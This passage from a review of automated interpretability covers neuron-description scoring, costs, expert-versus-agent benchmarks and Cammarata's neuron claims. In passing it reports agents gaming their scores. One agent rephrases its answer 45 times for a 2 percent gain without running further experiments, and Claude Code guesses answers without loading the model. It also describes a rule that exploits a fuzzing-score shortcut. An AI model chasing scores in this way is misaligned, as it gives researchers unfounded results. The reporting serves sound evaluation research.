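Random text is still easy to tell apart from text that activates the neuron, because it rarely contains anything close to what the neuron responds to. If the Colorado neuron had the vaguer description "names of US states", a judge would accept all 100 passages about Colorado and might wrongly accept 3 of 100 random ones, for an accuracy of 98.5 percent. If the random passages were replaced with ones about Utah and Wyoming, which don't activate the neuron, the judge would accept all of those too, and accuracy would fall to 50 percent. So the 95 percent figure doesn't measure how exact the descriptions are.

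In everyday use, most of a judge's alarms can be false even if it classifies 95 percent of passages correctly. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in 10 out of 10,000 passages, and the judge is wrong about 5 percent of both the active and the inactive ones. It will find nine or ten of the active passages and raise about 500 false alarms, so only about 2 percent of its alarms will be correct. Someone using the descriptions to search for a rare and dangerous pattern would have to check many passages.

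The simulation result is harder to achieve with a vague description. Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron, which damages the model's predictions, and then replaced its activations with ones that a model had simulated from the description. This recovered 73 percent of the damage that the test could have restored:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{damage without the neuron} - \text{damage with the simulated neuron}}{\text{most damage the test could restore}}$$

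Like OpenAI's stricter test, this measures the effect on the model, so a simulator that correctly predicts when a neuron fires but not how strongly scores lower. The 73 percent is a share of the damage that the test could restore. If removing a neuron caused 10 units of damage and the test could restore at most 8, then 73 percent would be 5.8 units, or 58 percent of the total. The result also covers only strong activations, and we can't tell from it what would happen if one replaced thousands of neurons at once, when small errors in each might add up.

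In another test, a model used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This works only if a description includes a real cause of the neuron's activity, but it doesn't have to include every cause. If a neuron responds to both Colorado and tornadoes, a description that mentions only Colorado would be enough.

testingthewaters proposes asking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than simply reading the prompt. None of Goodfire's headline figures answers that. A judge who knows that a neuron responds to Colorado may add little to what anyone can see in a prompt about Denver. The descriptions would be most useful for unusual prompts, where a reader couldn't easily guess what the model was going to do.

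### How much would it cost to describe every feature?

Choi and colleagues paid about $0.046 per neuron, or roughly $21,000 for all of Llama-3.1-8B. Agents cost more because they call a large model many times. *Automating interpretability with agents* puts the cost of one such agent at $0.39 to $1.70 per feature. The table applies these prices to the 34 million features that Templeton and colleagues extracted from one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet.

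| Method | Cost per feature | Cost for 34 million |
|---|---|---|
| One description, without a score (Paulo and colleagues) | $0.0002 | $6,800 |
| Detection and fuzzing scores with Llama 70B (Paulo and colleagues) | $0.013 | $430,000 |
| Best of 25 descriptions (Choi and colleagues) | $0.046 | $1.6 million |
| An agent | $0.39 to $1.70 | $13 million to $58 million |

Scoring a description costs about 60 times as much as writing it. Using agents costs much more still, although a company that trains frontier models could afford it for one layer. Most features in this dictionary did not activate in Templeton and colleagues' sample, and leaving those out would reduce the cost of using agents to between $5 million and $20 million. But a model has many layers, and the company would have to pay again for each new model.

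Agents are cheap compared with people. An analyst who earns $100,000 a year for 2,000 hours of work costs about 83 cents a minute, so the agent costs as much as half a minute to two minutes of the analyst's time.

A cheaper plan would be to describe every feature once and send agents only to those with bad scores. If one feature in ten needed an agent, the agents would cost between $1.3 million and $5.8 million. But van der Ben and colleagues found that single scores are unstable, so many agents would go to features that already had good descriptions, and some bad descriptions would be missed. Averaging several scores for each feature should help. Five rounds of detection for all 34 million features would add about $1 million at Paulo and colleagues' prices.

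## Are automated explanations as good as an expert's?

In OpenAI's 2023 study, people wrote better descriptions of neurons than GPT-4 did. Language models have improved a lot since, and in the most direct recent comparison, experts scored well below the software. But some of the experts' low-scoring descriptions seem to have been more accurate than the software's, so the scores are hard to trust. When researchers compared agents with published analyses and with features that experts had already chosen, the agents came close to the experts on some measures and fell far short on others.

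### What goes wrong in one-pass explanations?

Parkhamchuk and Payne began by checking Delphi's one-pass explanations by hand. They took the first 50 features from a dictionary of about 16,000 for layer 20 of Gemma-2-2b and had Claude Haiku 4.5 describe each one. A description passed only if it accounted for most of the feature's activations, fit in one or two short sentences, held up on edge cases, drew a clear boundary and mentioned any clear effect on the model's output.

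Nineteen of the 50 failed, or 38 percent.

| Failure | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | A long list of tokens that left out the feature's response to paragraph breaks |
| Describes the input when the feature is about the output | 7 | A description of the preceding text for a feature that predicts words to do with applications |
| Hard to read | 3 | 89 words listing days and times, for a feature that responds to times in formal event announcements |
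| Factually wrong | 2 | "Short substrings", for a feature that responds to tokens ending in "u" |

Only two descriptions were simply false. The 38 percent depends on strict criteria that Parkhamchuk and Payne chose. With only 50 features, the true rate for this dictionary could plausibly be from about 26 to 52 percent.

### Why did the experts score so badly?

To fix these failures, Parkhamchuk and Payne then built the agent that costs $0.39 to $1.70 per feature. It can look at weak activations as well as strong ones, see which tokens a feature promotes, steer the model, and write sentences designed to disprove its own hypothesis. One feature seemed to be about video, but the agent's sentences about music videos didn't activate it, and it turned out to respond to recorded evidence. Delphi had explained another feature as responding to the word "on", but the agent correctly found that it responds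 to nouns related to television.

They also asked interpretability researchers to describe features using Neuronpedia, where they could type in test sentences and steer the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote all the automated explanations and judged all three sets. These are the average scores, in percent, on the 27 features that all three methods described:

| | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Full average | Features won |
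|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1 | 78.8 | 87.5 | 83.8 | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9 | 76.5 | 87.5 | 81.6 | 13 |
| Experts | 58.0 | 58.9 | 85.9 | 67.6 | 1 |

In detection, the judge decides which passages fit the description, and in fuzzing, which marked words fit it. Guessing scores 50 on both. For the embedding score, a computer compares the meaning of the description with that of each passage, without a judge.

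The summary at the top of the post gives 58 percent for the experts, 82 for the agent and 84 for Delphi, but the experts' figure is their detection score, while the other two are full averages. On full averages, the experts still trail Delphi by 16 points, a large gap. The agent and Delphi are effectively tied, so the agent's experiments brought no benefit that these scores could measure.

One of the 27 features responds to the phrase "so far". Delphi described it that way, and its explanation scored 97.5 percent on detection. The experts found that the feature also responds to "thus far" and "to date", and specified which word of each phrase activates it, but their explanation scored 59 percent.

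To see how odd this is, suppose the test had 100 active passages and 100 inactive ones, and 95 of the active ones contained "so far". With Delphi's description, the judge would accept those 95 and reject everything else, for a score of (0.95 + 1)/2, or 97.5 percent. The experts' description also covers the other five, so a careful judge would score 100. The more exact description adds only 2.5 points because few passages contain the rarer phrases. For the score to fall to 59, the judge must have misapplied the description to dozens of passages. It would get that score by accepting only 18 of the active passages, or by accepting 90 of them along with 72 inactive ones that contained "so" or "to".

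A mistake by the experts is unlikely to have caused this. Even if the feature didn't respond to "thus far" or "to date", the score would barely change, because few ordinary passages contain either phrase. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the qualifications confused the judge. More than 98 percent of a feature's activations are weaker than the ones at the top of its dashboard, and the weaker ones look much noisier. Experts who try to cover them write longer descriptions with more conditions. Neuronpedia's players had a similar problem in 2023, when "the word 'cat'" could outscore a more accurate description.

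### Is the fault in the experts, the score or the features?

The experts may have been worse at describing features. Parkhamchuk and Payne consider the experts' descriptions better than the automated ones, but they judged them by the same five criteria that the experts were trying to meet. A blind comparison by outsiders would be more convincing. We can't tell from the scores which descriptions are better, because the experts wrote for a human reader and a language model did the scoring. The same model also wrote the automated descriptions, and its own style may be easier for it to apply.

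A small study of image models suggests that people can understand a feature and still score badly. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), people described two SAE features and then predicted how strongly new images would activate them. Most people correctly identified the two concepts, "branches" and "water", but they had more trouble with the predictions, and a language model scored higher overall.

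There is better evidence that the score is the problem. Parkhamchuk and Payne wrote a simple script that tried several styles of description and kept whichever scored highest, and it beat both Delphi and the agent. The agent itself drifted toward Delphi's style as they adjusted its instructions. On one feature it tested four theories, then rephrased its answer 45 times, trying for a 2 percent gain, without running another experiment. It sometimes found a correct description and then revised it into a worse one. It also rarely used steering, because learning what a feature does to the output didn't raise its score. An agent can instead describe a feature's input and output separately. In *From Input to Output* (2026), this approach outscored methods that covered only one of the two.

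Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that a method can get a high fuzzing score without using the explanation. In the fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia stores for GPT-2 small, passages that activate a feature average 1.9 marked words, while inactive passages average 3.6. Chen wrote a rule that only counts the marked words. Given the number of marked words in the inactive passages, the rule scored 96.9 percent on 500 features, compared with 83.8 percent for the language models that had read the explanations. A version that had to work out the number scored about 90 percent. Chen found a similar giveaway in the current version of Delphi.

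The language-model judges don't seem to have relied on this shortcut. When Chen rebuilt the tests so that both kinds of passage had the same pattern of marks, the counting rule did no better than chance, but a Llama judge's score hardly changed. The explanations also carry information. On freshly selected passages, a commercial scoring model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the true activations when it had the right explanation, and 0.013 when Chen shuffled the explanations. We should still be wary of treating a fuzzing score of 79 percent as a grade for the explanation. But the shortcut doesn't explain why the experts came last, since the same clues were available whoever wrote the description.

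Parkhamchuk and Payne suspect that the features themselves are the main limit, because many have no clean description for anyone to find. They sorted the 27 features by how much of each one's activation came from its most common token. The table gives the full average scores for each group:

| Share from the most common token | Features | Experts | Agent | Delphi | Delphi's lead over experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
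| At least 50% | 5 | 70.0 | 91.6 | 89.5 | 19.5 |
| 20 to 50% | 12 | 70.2 | 83.1 | 87.2 | 17.0 |
| 10 to 20% | 5 | 67.0 | 75.6 | 77.6 | 10.6 |
| Under 10% | 5 | 59.5 | 74.2 | 76.2 | 16.7 |

Messy features can't be the main reason for the experts' low scores. All three methods do worst on the most diffuse features, which fits the suspicion that messiness is to blame. But Delphi's lead over the experts is largest on features that respond mostly to a single token, which should be the easiest to describe. The experts' scores are most likely low because of how the judge handles long, conditional descriptions.

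Even then, the better description would depend on the purpose. Delphi's descriptions are better for software that has to sort millions of passages. An analyst who wants to know whether a feature also responds to "to date" needs the experts' version.

### Can an agent reproduce a published analysis?

A harder task is to explain a circuit, a group of attention heads and MLPs that together produce one behaviour. Experts have published several analyses of circuits, so Haklay, Prakash and colleagues used six of them as an answer key in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*.

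One of the six circuits lets GPT-2 small complete the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The original researchers found 26 heads in this circuit, and Haklay and colleagues used 18 of them, which fall into six groups. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from "John", and a group called name movers copies "Mary" to the end. The other circuits handle the same task in another small model, compare years, form acronyms, recall an object's colour and keep track of which object is in which box.

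Haklay and colleagues gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 the list of components in each circuit and asked it to work out what each does. The agent could see where a head attends and which words its output favours. It could also replace a component's output with the output from a different prompt and see how the model's answer changed. In each round it proposed several hypotheses and designed experiments to tell them apart. It made 6,382 tool calls, or about 14 per component over four or five rounds. Claude then grouped components that seemed to have the same function, and GPT-5 judged whether the descriptions matched the published ones.

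For comparison, Claude also described each component in a single pass from a fixed set of results. Both systems matched many of the published descriptions, but neither was consistently as good as the experts. The agent was not consistently better than the single pass.

The experiments still had some use. For one of the name movers, the agent tried a sentence about a company sending a proposal to a client and concluded that the head works for people's names but not for companies. The single-pass system couldn't have run that test. But a judge that only checks whether the description matches "name mover" gives no credit for the extra finding.

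The answer key also has mistakes. The published analysis of Pythia-160M labels one component a "previous-token" head, meaning it attends to the word just before. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary passages, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42 percent of cases. The label may fit better on the narrow task it was originally written for, but an agent that described the head more accurately could still lose marks.

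The box-tracking circuit has similar problems. According to its published analysis, 40 heads fetch the object in the box that the prompt asks about. One of these heads attended most to the correct object in 90 percent of 500 examples, and another did so in only 2 percent. A third head most strongly favoured one of the wrong objects in 66 percent. The published label may describe the group as a whole, but it describes some of the heads poorly.

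The agent may also have known some of the answers already. When asked about the Mary and John circuit, Claude Opus 4.1 listed heads by layer and number, and their roles, without running any experiments. GPT-5, the judge, remembered much of the circuit too. Claude's recall would have been easy to miss, because it never mentioned recognising the task, seldom used the published terms and still made mistakes. Claude didn't recognise the box-tracking circuit, but it guessed a mechanism much like the published one. Such informed guesses are easier when researchers have studied only a few simple behaviours.

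To find out how much Claude relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with scrambled ones. For the Mary and John circuit, accuracy hardly fell until more than 70 percent of the mixture was scrambled, then fell sharply, so Claude wasn't answering from memory alone. At lower levels of scrambling, Claude may have been filling gaps from memory, or the real pattern may still have been visible through the noise.

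### Testing explanations without an answer key

Haklay and colleagues then devised a test that doesn't need the experts' answers. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly affect the model's predictions. One set of a head's weights controls where it attends, and another controls what it copies from there. They swapped each set separately and defined the distance between two heads as

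$$\mathrm{dist}(h_1, h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{\text{attend}}} + \sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{\text{copy}}}\right)$$

where each JSD measures how much that swap changed the model's predictions. They then checked whether heads in the same group were closer to one another than to heads in other groups, using the silhouette score

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

Here $a$ is a head's average distance to the rest of its own group and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other group. A head with $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.3$ scores 0.33, and a negative score means that the head is closer to another group than to its own. These are the averages for the five circuits they tested:

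| Circuit | Experts' groups | Agent's groups | Single-pass groups | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 | −0.28 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 | −0.24 |
| Acronyms | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.18 |
| Object colours | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.28 |
| Objects in boxes | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.24 |

The experts' groups scored highest on four circuits and tied for highest on the fifth. This is the best evidence in the paper that experts still do better work, because the comparison doesn't assume the experts are right. But results varied a lot from run to run, and the agent's best run beat the experts on three of the five circuits. An analyst could therefore run the agent many times and use the swap test to choose a grouping.

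The swap test checks only whether the right heads are grouped together. An agent could put all the name movers in one group, describe their function incorrectly, and still get full marks. A correct grouping might also fail the test if two heads do the same job in different layers and each depends on information in the form its own layer uses.

Researchers can avoid memorised answers by building new circuits. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, using 84 tiny transformers that other researchers had trained to follow known programs, such as one that calculates the fraction of letters so far that are "x". Because the programs are known, so is the job of each of the 163 components. The agent had to assign each component one of five roles, describe what it does and work out the overall task.

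The agent assigned the right role 79 percent of the time and identified the overall task 83 percent of the time, using the best underlying model for each measure. Always choosing the most common role would be right 44 percent of the time, so the role score is less impressive than it looks. The agent's written descriptions were weaker, with an average quality of at most 0.59 out of 1.

The agent's hypotheses usually followed from what it had observed, but it had most of its trouble testing them. GPT-5.4 planned the soundest tests, but only 52 percent of its code ran without an error. Claude Sonnet 4.6's code ran 93 percent of the time, but its tests were less complete. Khan and colleagues also let Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, work without a set procedure. It ran a causal test in only 15 of 31 tasks, and in four others it guessed the answer from the examples without loading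 the model.

Success on the tiny models was a poor guide to success on a real one. Gemini 3.1 Pro was best at identifying the tiny models' overall task, but on a ten-part circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, it described one component correctly and seven wrongly. These errors often came from treating evidence that a component was related to the answer as proof that it helped produce the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight components correctly and two partly correctly. Khan and colleagues recommend using agents as assistants and showing people the agents' failed experiments as well as their conclusions.

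### Can agents find the right feature among 131,072?

Explorers often start with a concept and need to find a feature for it. Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, tested ten agents on this search in Gemma-2-9B, an open model with nine billion parameters. Each of the 20 tasks specified a concept, such as Portuguese text, tax filing or weather forecasts, and one of two layers, each with a dictionary of 131,072 features. The agent could write texts, see which features they activated most and measure particular candidates before submitting one feature. Each agent attempted every task three times.

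Tan and colleagues compared the submitted features with ones that experts had already chosen. The "rank" score depends on how prominent the feature is among all the active ones:

$$\text{Rank} = 100 \times \frac{2\, r_{\text{expert}}}{r_{\text{agent}} + r_{\text{expert}}}$$

where $r$ is the feature's average position when all the features are sorted by activation on texts about the concept. The expert feature therefore always scores 100, and a more prominent one would score higher. "Selectivity" measures how well the feature separates those texts from similar-looking ones, such as an English sentence about Portuguese. It is 100 for perfect separation and 0 for chance. "Steering" measures how much of the concept appears in the model's answers when software strengthens the feature. The overall score is the average of the three.

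| | Overall | Rank | Selectivity | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' features | 85.56 | 100.00 | 98.92 | 57.75 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.82 | 74.30 | 92.91 | 30.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.41 | 75.35 | 91.89 | 28.99 |
| Grok 4.6 | 62.93 | 67.21 | 90.11 | 31.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.28 | 51.65 | 90.03 | 30.16 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (lowest overall) | 50.27 | 46.92 | 83.36 | 20.54 |

The agents nearly matched the experts on selectivity but scored only about half as high on steering. Some of their searches were very good. When looking for a feature about cats, Claude Opus 5 found one that responded strongly to sentences about cats, then tested it on "Copycat killer" and got an even stronger response. This showed that the feature was detecting the letters "cat", so Claude chose the experts' feature instead.

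Agents also misread their own results. In one search for a Portuguese feature, Claude Opus 5 sensibly tested matching passages in Portuguese, Spanish and English, but then submitted a feature that had responded more strongly to the English (4.50) than to the Portuguese (3.81). In a search for a medical-symptom feature, GLM-5.2 found that its candidate responded strongly to a patient history with no symptoms in it, and dismissed this as negligible. A person looking at the numbers would probably have caught both mistakes.

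The comparison favours the experts in at least two ways. Tan and colleagues confirmed most of the expert features on the texts they later used for scoring, which the agents never saw, so the experts' selectivity score of 98.92 partly reflects how the features were chosen. The agents also could not try steering before submitting a feature, though a person on Neuronpedia can do so in seconds. The difference in steering scores may therefore be due as much to the tools as to skill.

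An expert's choice isn't always the best one, either. For property listings, the experts' feature had a steering effect of 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, while two features that agents found reached 0.90 and 0.94. But those two also made a third to a half of the model's answers repetitive or incoherent. GPT-5.6 Sol found a Portuguese feature that separated the texts perfectly and steered slightly better than the experts' (88.75 to 85.00). It scored only 3.97 for rank, because its average position was about 643 and the experts' was 13, but that wouldn't matter to someone who wants to make the model write Portuguese.

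Results also varied between runs. All three attempts led to the same feature on only 20 to 55 percent of tasks, depending on the agent. Taking the best of three attempts would have raised Grok 4.6's steering score from 31.47 to 46.00. An agent that could test steering for itself might achieve much of that gain.

The benchmark can't show whether a person would have done better than an agent under the same conditions, because no people took part. The experts' features were a fixed list, and Tan and colleagues don't report how long it took to assemble.

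### Small models and older agents

All of these tests used models far smaller than those at the frontier. Some of the agents were also well behind the best available in December 2026.

| Test | Model under study | Models running the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Parkhamchuk and Payne | Gemma-2-2b | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Haklay and colleagues | GPT-2 small up to LLaMA-7B | Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Khan and colleagues | Tiny transformers and Llama-3-8B | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and a small Qwen model |
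| Tan and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | Ten models, including Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol |

Claude Opus 4.1 dates from 2025, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was the small, cheap model of its generation. Even the agents in the September benchmark predate Claude Fable 5.2, which Raschka ranked first among public models in December. Newer agents will probably make fewer coding errors and misread fewer measurements. In Tan and colleagues' results, models that scored higher on a general ability index tended to do better overall. However, only four models had comparable scores, and the link with steering was weaker.

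Results for larger models are harder to predict. In the swap test, the agent fell furthest behind the experts on the box-tracking circuit, which has 64 heads and comes from the largest of the models. That is only one case, but anyone exploring a frontier model should expect large circuits. Repeating these tests with a newer agent would require new circuits, because the published answers may be in its training data.

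## What do people notice that automated pipelines miss?

All of those tests used tasks set in advance, so noticing something nobody had asked about earned no credit. The evidence for whether people notice such things comes from individual cases. The most discussed case of 2026 concerns a neuron that experts had misunderstood for years, according to one of them.

### The neuron for cats and cars

Neuron 4e:55 in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds strongly to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In* (2020), which Cammarata wrote with Chris Olah and others, helped make it the standard example of a neuron that responds to unrelated things. In 2023, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* still used it to explain why researchers needed a better unit of analysis than the neuron.

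Researchers using feature visualisation thought an InceptionV1 neuron detected animals. The network's training photographs include many cats and dogs, so whiskers and fur appeared in the synthetic images. Cammarata now considers that reading a mistake. In *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, the Chinese journalist 高 (2026) describes what Cammarata's team did differently.

The team made the software stay closer to the way real photographs activate the neuron, and also looked at what suppressed the neuron most. Pointed fox faces, jets of flame, the fronts of cars and V-shaped sprays from fireboats activated it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppressed it. The team concluded that the neuron detects a V shape.

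These examples fit a V, but someone who has a V in mind can find one in many pictures. A stricter test would use plain drawings of Vs at different widths and angles, much as Cammarata, Goh and colleagues used artificial curves to test the curve neurons.

Eyesight only partly explains why people found the V. A labelling program would probably also have described the old images as "cats and cars", and it might well have found the V from the new ones. The people's contribution was to suspect that the pictures, rather than the network, were at fault.

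Cammarata's team also re-examined the circuit that first suggested superposition, which Olah and Cammarata had found in 2019. Olah and Cammarata had seen a car feature seem to spread into a group of unrelated dog neurons, and thought the network was storing the car there for later neurons to recover. For the new study, agents traced the signals and cut connections to see what changed. According to 高, the team concluded that the "dog" neurons respond to anything symmetrical that faces the camera, and that they send their output to circuits for both cars and dogs.

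The original reading rested on very little evidence. Cammarata writes that this was the only such circuit the two of them showed or Cammarata ever saw, and knows of no example from anyone else. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues are separate evidence that superposition can happen, but they can't show whether it explains InceptionV1.

### How much does Cammarata's essay establish?

The essay also estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in Qwen3-32B, a current language model, have one main job, often with small related offshoots. This estimate comes from preliminary audits in which the team judged each neuron's positive and negative poles separately. Roughly another 7 percent of poles had two related jobs, and the team did not yet understand the other 2 to 4 percent.

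There is less published evidence for models with trillions of parameters. Cammarata reports similar results on one of them, Kimi K3, but the essay leaves the details to a companion paper, whose main results come from a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters.

According to the headline, 99 percent of neurons are clearly visible. In the essay, that figure applies to the last layer of an InceptionV1 that Cammarata had updated with modern architectural improvements, not to language models.

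Cammarata explains most of the remaining odd mixtures by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts detecting something related to what it already detects, then something related to that. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A labelling program that looks for one description to fit every passage could easily miss the link, even though the language model it uses can expand the abbreviation.

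Explanations like this may be too easy to find, because almost any two things can be connected in enough steps. 高 illustrates the idea with a neuron that responds first to yellow rapeseed flowers, then to dogs in flower fields, and finally to broccoli. The order in which responses appear during training can test such an explanation, since "diy" should come before "do it yourself". Cammarata has watched neurons grow and reports that the pattern holds everywhere so far, but a count that included failures would be more convincing.

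Cammarata cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to ten and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were readable, but they responded to broader categories of patterns. For example, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten separate detectors for curves at different angles. If crowding causes superposition, each neuron might have responded to a jumble of unrelated patterns instead.

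This is good evidence that a crowded network can respond by drawing coarser distinctions. It is weaker evidence against superposition in general, because curves are common in photographs. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues stored extra features in overlapping directions only when the features were rare.

The essay attracted attention well beyond the field. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work while OpenAI was discussing acquiring or partnering with Goodfire. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives objections from three other researchers.

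Chris Potts of Stanford University said the post was little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier. "Hunch" was a fair description in October, and Cammarata calls it an informal essay and a working hypothesis. A month later, Tigges and colleagues supplied some of the missing measurements and also concluded that some neurons really are polysemantic.

A harsher objection came from Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who thinks the post gives the public an unrealistic picture. Hilton puts the share of the best models' inner workings that anyone understands at under 0.01 percent. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 percent can both be right, because they measure different things. Someone who knows 90 percent of the words in a foreign book may still not follow its argument. Cammarata agrees that nobody yet knows how much combinations of neurons matter.

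Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues explain that their team had already moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well. From that point of view, readable neurons matter only if they help solve one of those problems.

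Arora and colleagues had already returned to neurons in January, before Cammarata did. Linsefors (2026) reaches a similar view with a different argument in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that the running total passed between layers needs compression much more than the MLP neurons do.

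### Spiders, Spider-Man and the word "spider"

Cammarata traces recursive generalization to a forgotten subsection of *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, which Goh, Cammarata, Voss and colleagues published in 2021. The paper also reports an unexpected find in CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions. One of CLIP's neurons responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and images of the written word "spider".

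If CLIP treats a written word much like the thing it names, writing might fool it. Researchers stuck a label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod.

Software that matched neurons to a fixed list of visible objects would have missed what the spider neuron's examples had in common, unless the list included it. Today, a language model that can read images could probably describe the neuron from those examples. Thinking of the apple also required considering what someone might do once they knew what the neuron responds to.

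### What did the label leave out about "John"?

A neuron's description can be accurate and still omit the most useful fact about it. For example, Shone and Dunlap found a neuron that pushes Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct toward "John" in two unrelated contexts, but its automated description covers only when it activates.

The neuron is also easy to misread because of its sign. Neurons in this model have a gate, and this one's gate is open only when its activation is negative. The neuron therefore adds a negative multiple of its fixed output vector, $w$. If its activation is −3, for example, it adds $-3w$, which points toward "John". An explorer who looked up the words promoted by $w$ would find words the neuron suppresses.

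Shone and Dunlap noticed this because they chose to look at the output, not just because they read passages more carefully. They used the Jacobian lens to turn output vectors into words, and software can do that for every neuron. Describing the input when a feature is about the output was also one of the common failures behind the 38 percent that Parkhamchuk and Payne counted.

Looking at neurons' outputs changes how muddled they seem in general. Because $w$ is fixed, a neuron can respond to many unrelated texts and still add the same thing each time. A neuron is muddled in a stronger sense if what it adds combines two unrelated concepts, which Shone and Dunlap found in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers.

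Shone and Dunlap did this work at Anthropic, so part of Cammarata's view has support from outside Goodfire. But their method could miss a second concept that no single token expresses, because the basic lens is limited to single tokens.

Their results on facts also help explain why Hilton can be pessimistic even though individual neurons look easy to interpret. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. An explorer who understood one of them perfectly would have only a small part of the explanation.

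### How easily do people see patterns that aren't there?

Shone and Dunlap list several reasons why researchers gave up on neurons. One is that explanations change with the texts a researcher uses. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues demonstrated this on Google's language model BERT in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They looked at which sentences from four collections activated each neuron most.

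In a collection of Quora questions, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meaning of songs, which seemed to show clearly what the neuron responds to. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences were about dated events, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In a collection of novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Across four collections, the researchers found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron.

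They then tested how readily people see patterns. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained a neuron's top examples, the top examples for a random direction in the model, or a random selection. Two people judged each set.

| Sentences shown | Sets | Both saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
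| Top examples for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random selection | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

When the sentences were random, both annotators saw a pattern in 4 of the 29 sets, and only one did in another 11. Individual annotators therefore saw a pattern in 19 of 58 judgements, or about a third. This individual rate is the relevant one for most explorers, because they work alone.

Some of these patterns may have been real, because a random set of Wikipedia sentences can easily include several about sport. The patterns were also weaker, covering about five of the ten sentences on average, compared with nearly seven for neurons. Even so, the result is a strong reason to be cautious about convincing displays. Annotators also varied widely, seeing from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per set, though they didn't all judge the same sets.

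People found patterns in the top examples for random directions as often as in those for neurons. BERT places sentences on similar topics close together, so the sentences that lie furthest in almost any direction tend to resemble one another. A clear theme among a neuron's top examples therefore doesn't prove that the neuron represents that theme.

Unusual sentences added to the problem. The most outlying 1 percent of the Quora sentences made up 48 percent of all top examples from that collection, so annotators kept seeing the same ones. But the illusion persisted even when the researchers removed the most outlying 10 percent.

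This study is weaker evidence about the neurons that Cammarata studies, because its "neurons" are the 768 numbers in BERT's final summary of a sentence, not hidden units of an MLP. Those numbers belong to the running total, where Linsefors does expect something like superposition. The annotators' mistakes would matter for either kind of unit.

People's sense of their own understanding can also mislead them. In the experiment by Colin and colleagues, people felt most confident about features from the model whose responses they predicted worst.

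A labelling program that saw only the Quora sentences would probably make the same mistake about neuron 221. It may also be no better at rejecting random sentences, since it is usually instructed to describe every feature. However, software can easily check a description against all four collections, whereas a person has to read another thirty sentences for each neuron.

People can also miss real patterns because they are looking at the wrong units. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues spent months studying the curve neurons of InceptionV1, but the set they found had gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied SAEs to the network's early layers and found additional curve detectors that fill some of these gaps and weren't apparent from examining individual neurons.

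The same study found that SAEs could split some polysemantic neurons into simpler features. By contrast, Cammarata reportedly found that SAE features responded several times more broadly than the original neurons. Both findings could be true, since an SAE may recover real curve detectors and still blur other patterns. Someone who explores only neurons or only SAE features may therefore miss something.

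### Which misses come from the data, the score or the question?

Most of these misses have fairly simple causes. The table adds two from the comparisons of experts with software and agents.

| Miss | Who made it | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The neuron's push toward "John" | Software | Data: a description of the input only | Include the words it promotes |
| The V shape | Experts | Data: misleading synthetic images | Use better images and look at both poles |
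| The other patterns of neuron 221 | Readers of one collection | Data: too narrow a range of text | Use several collections |
| The missing curve detectors | Experts | Data: individual neurons only | Search for directions as well |
| "Thus far" and "to date" as triggers of the "so far" feature | Software | Score: almost no reward for rare cases | Test rare cases separately |
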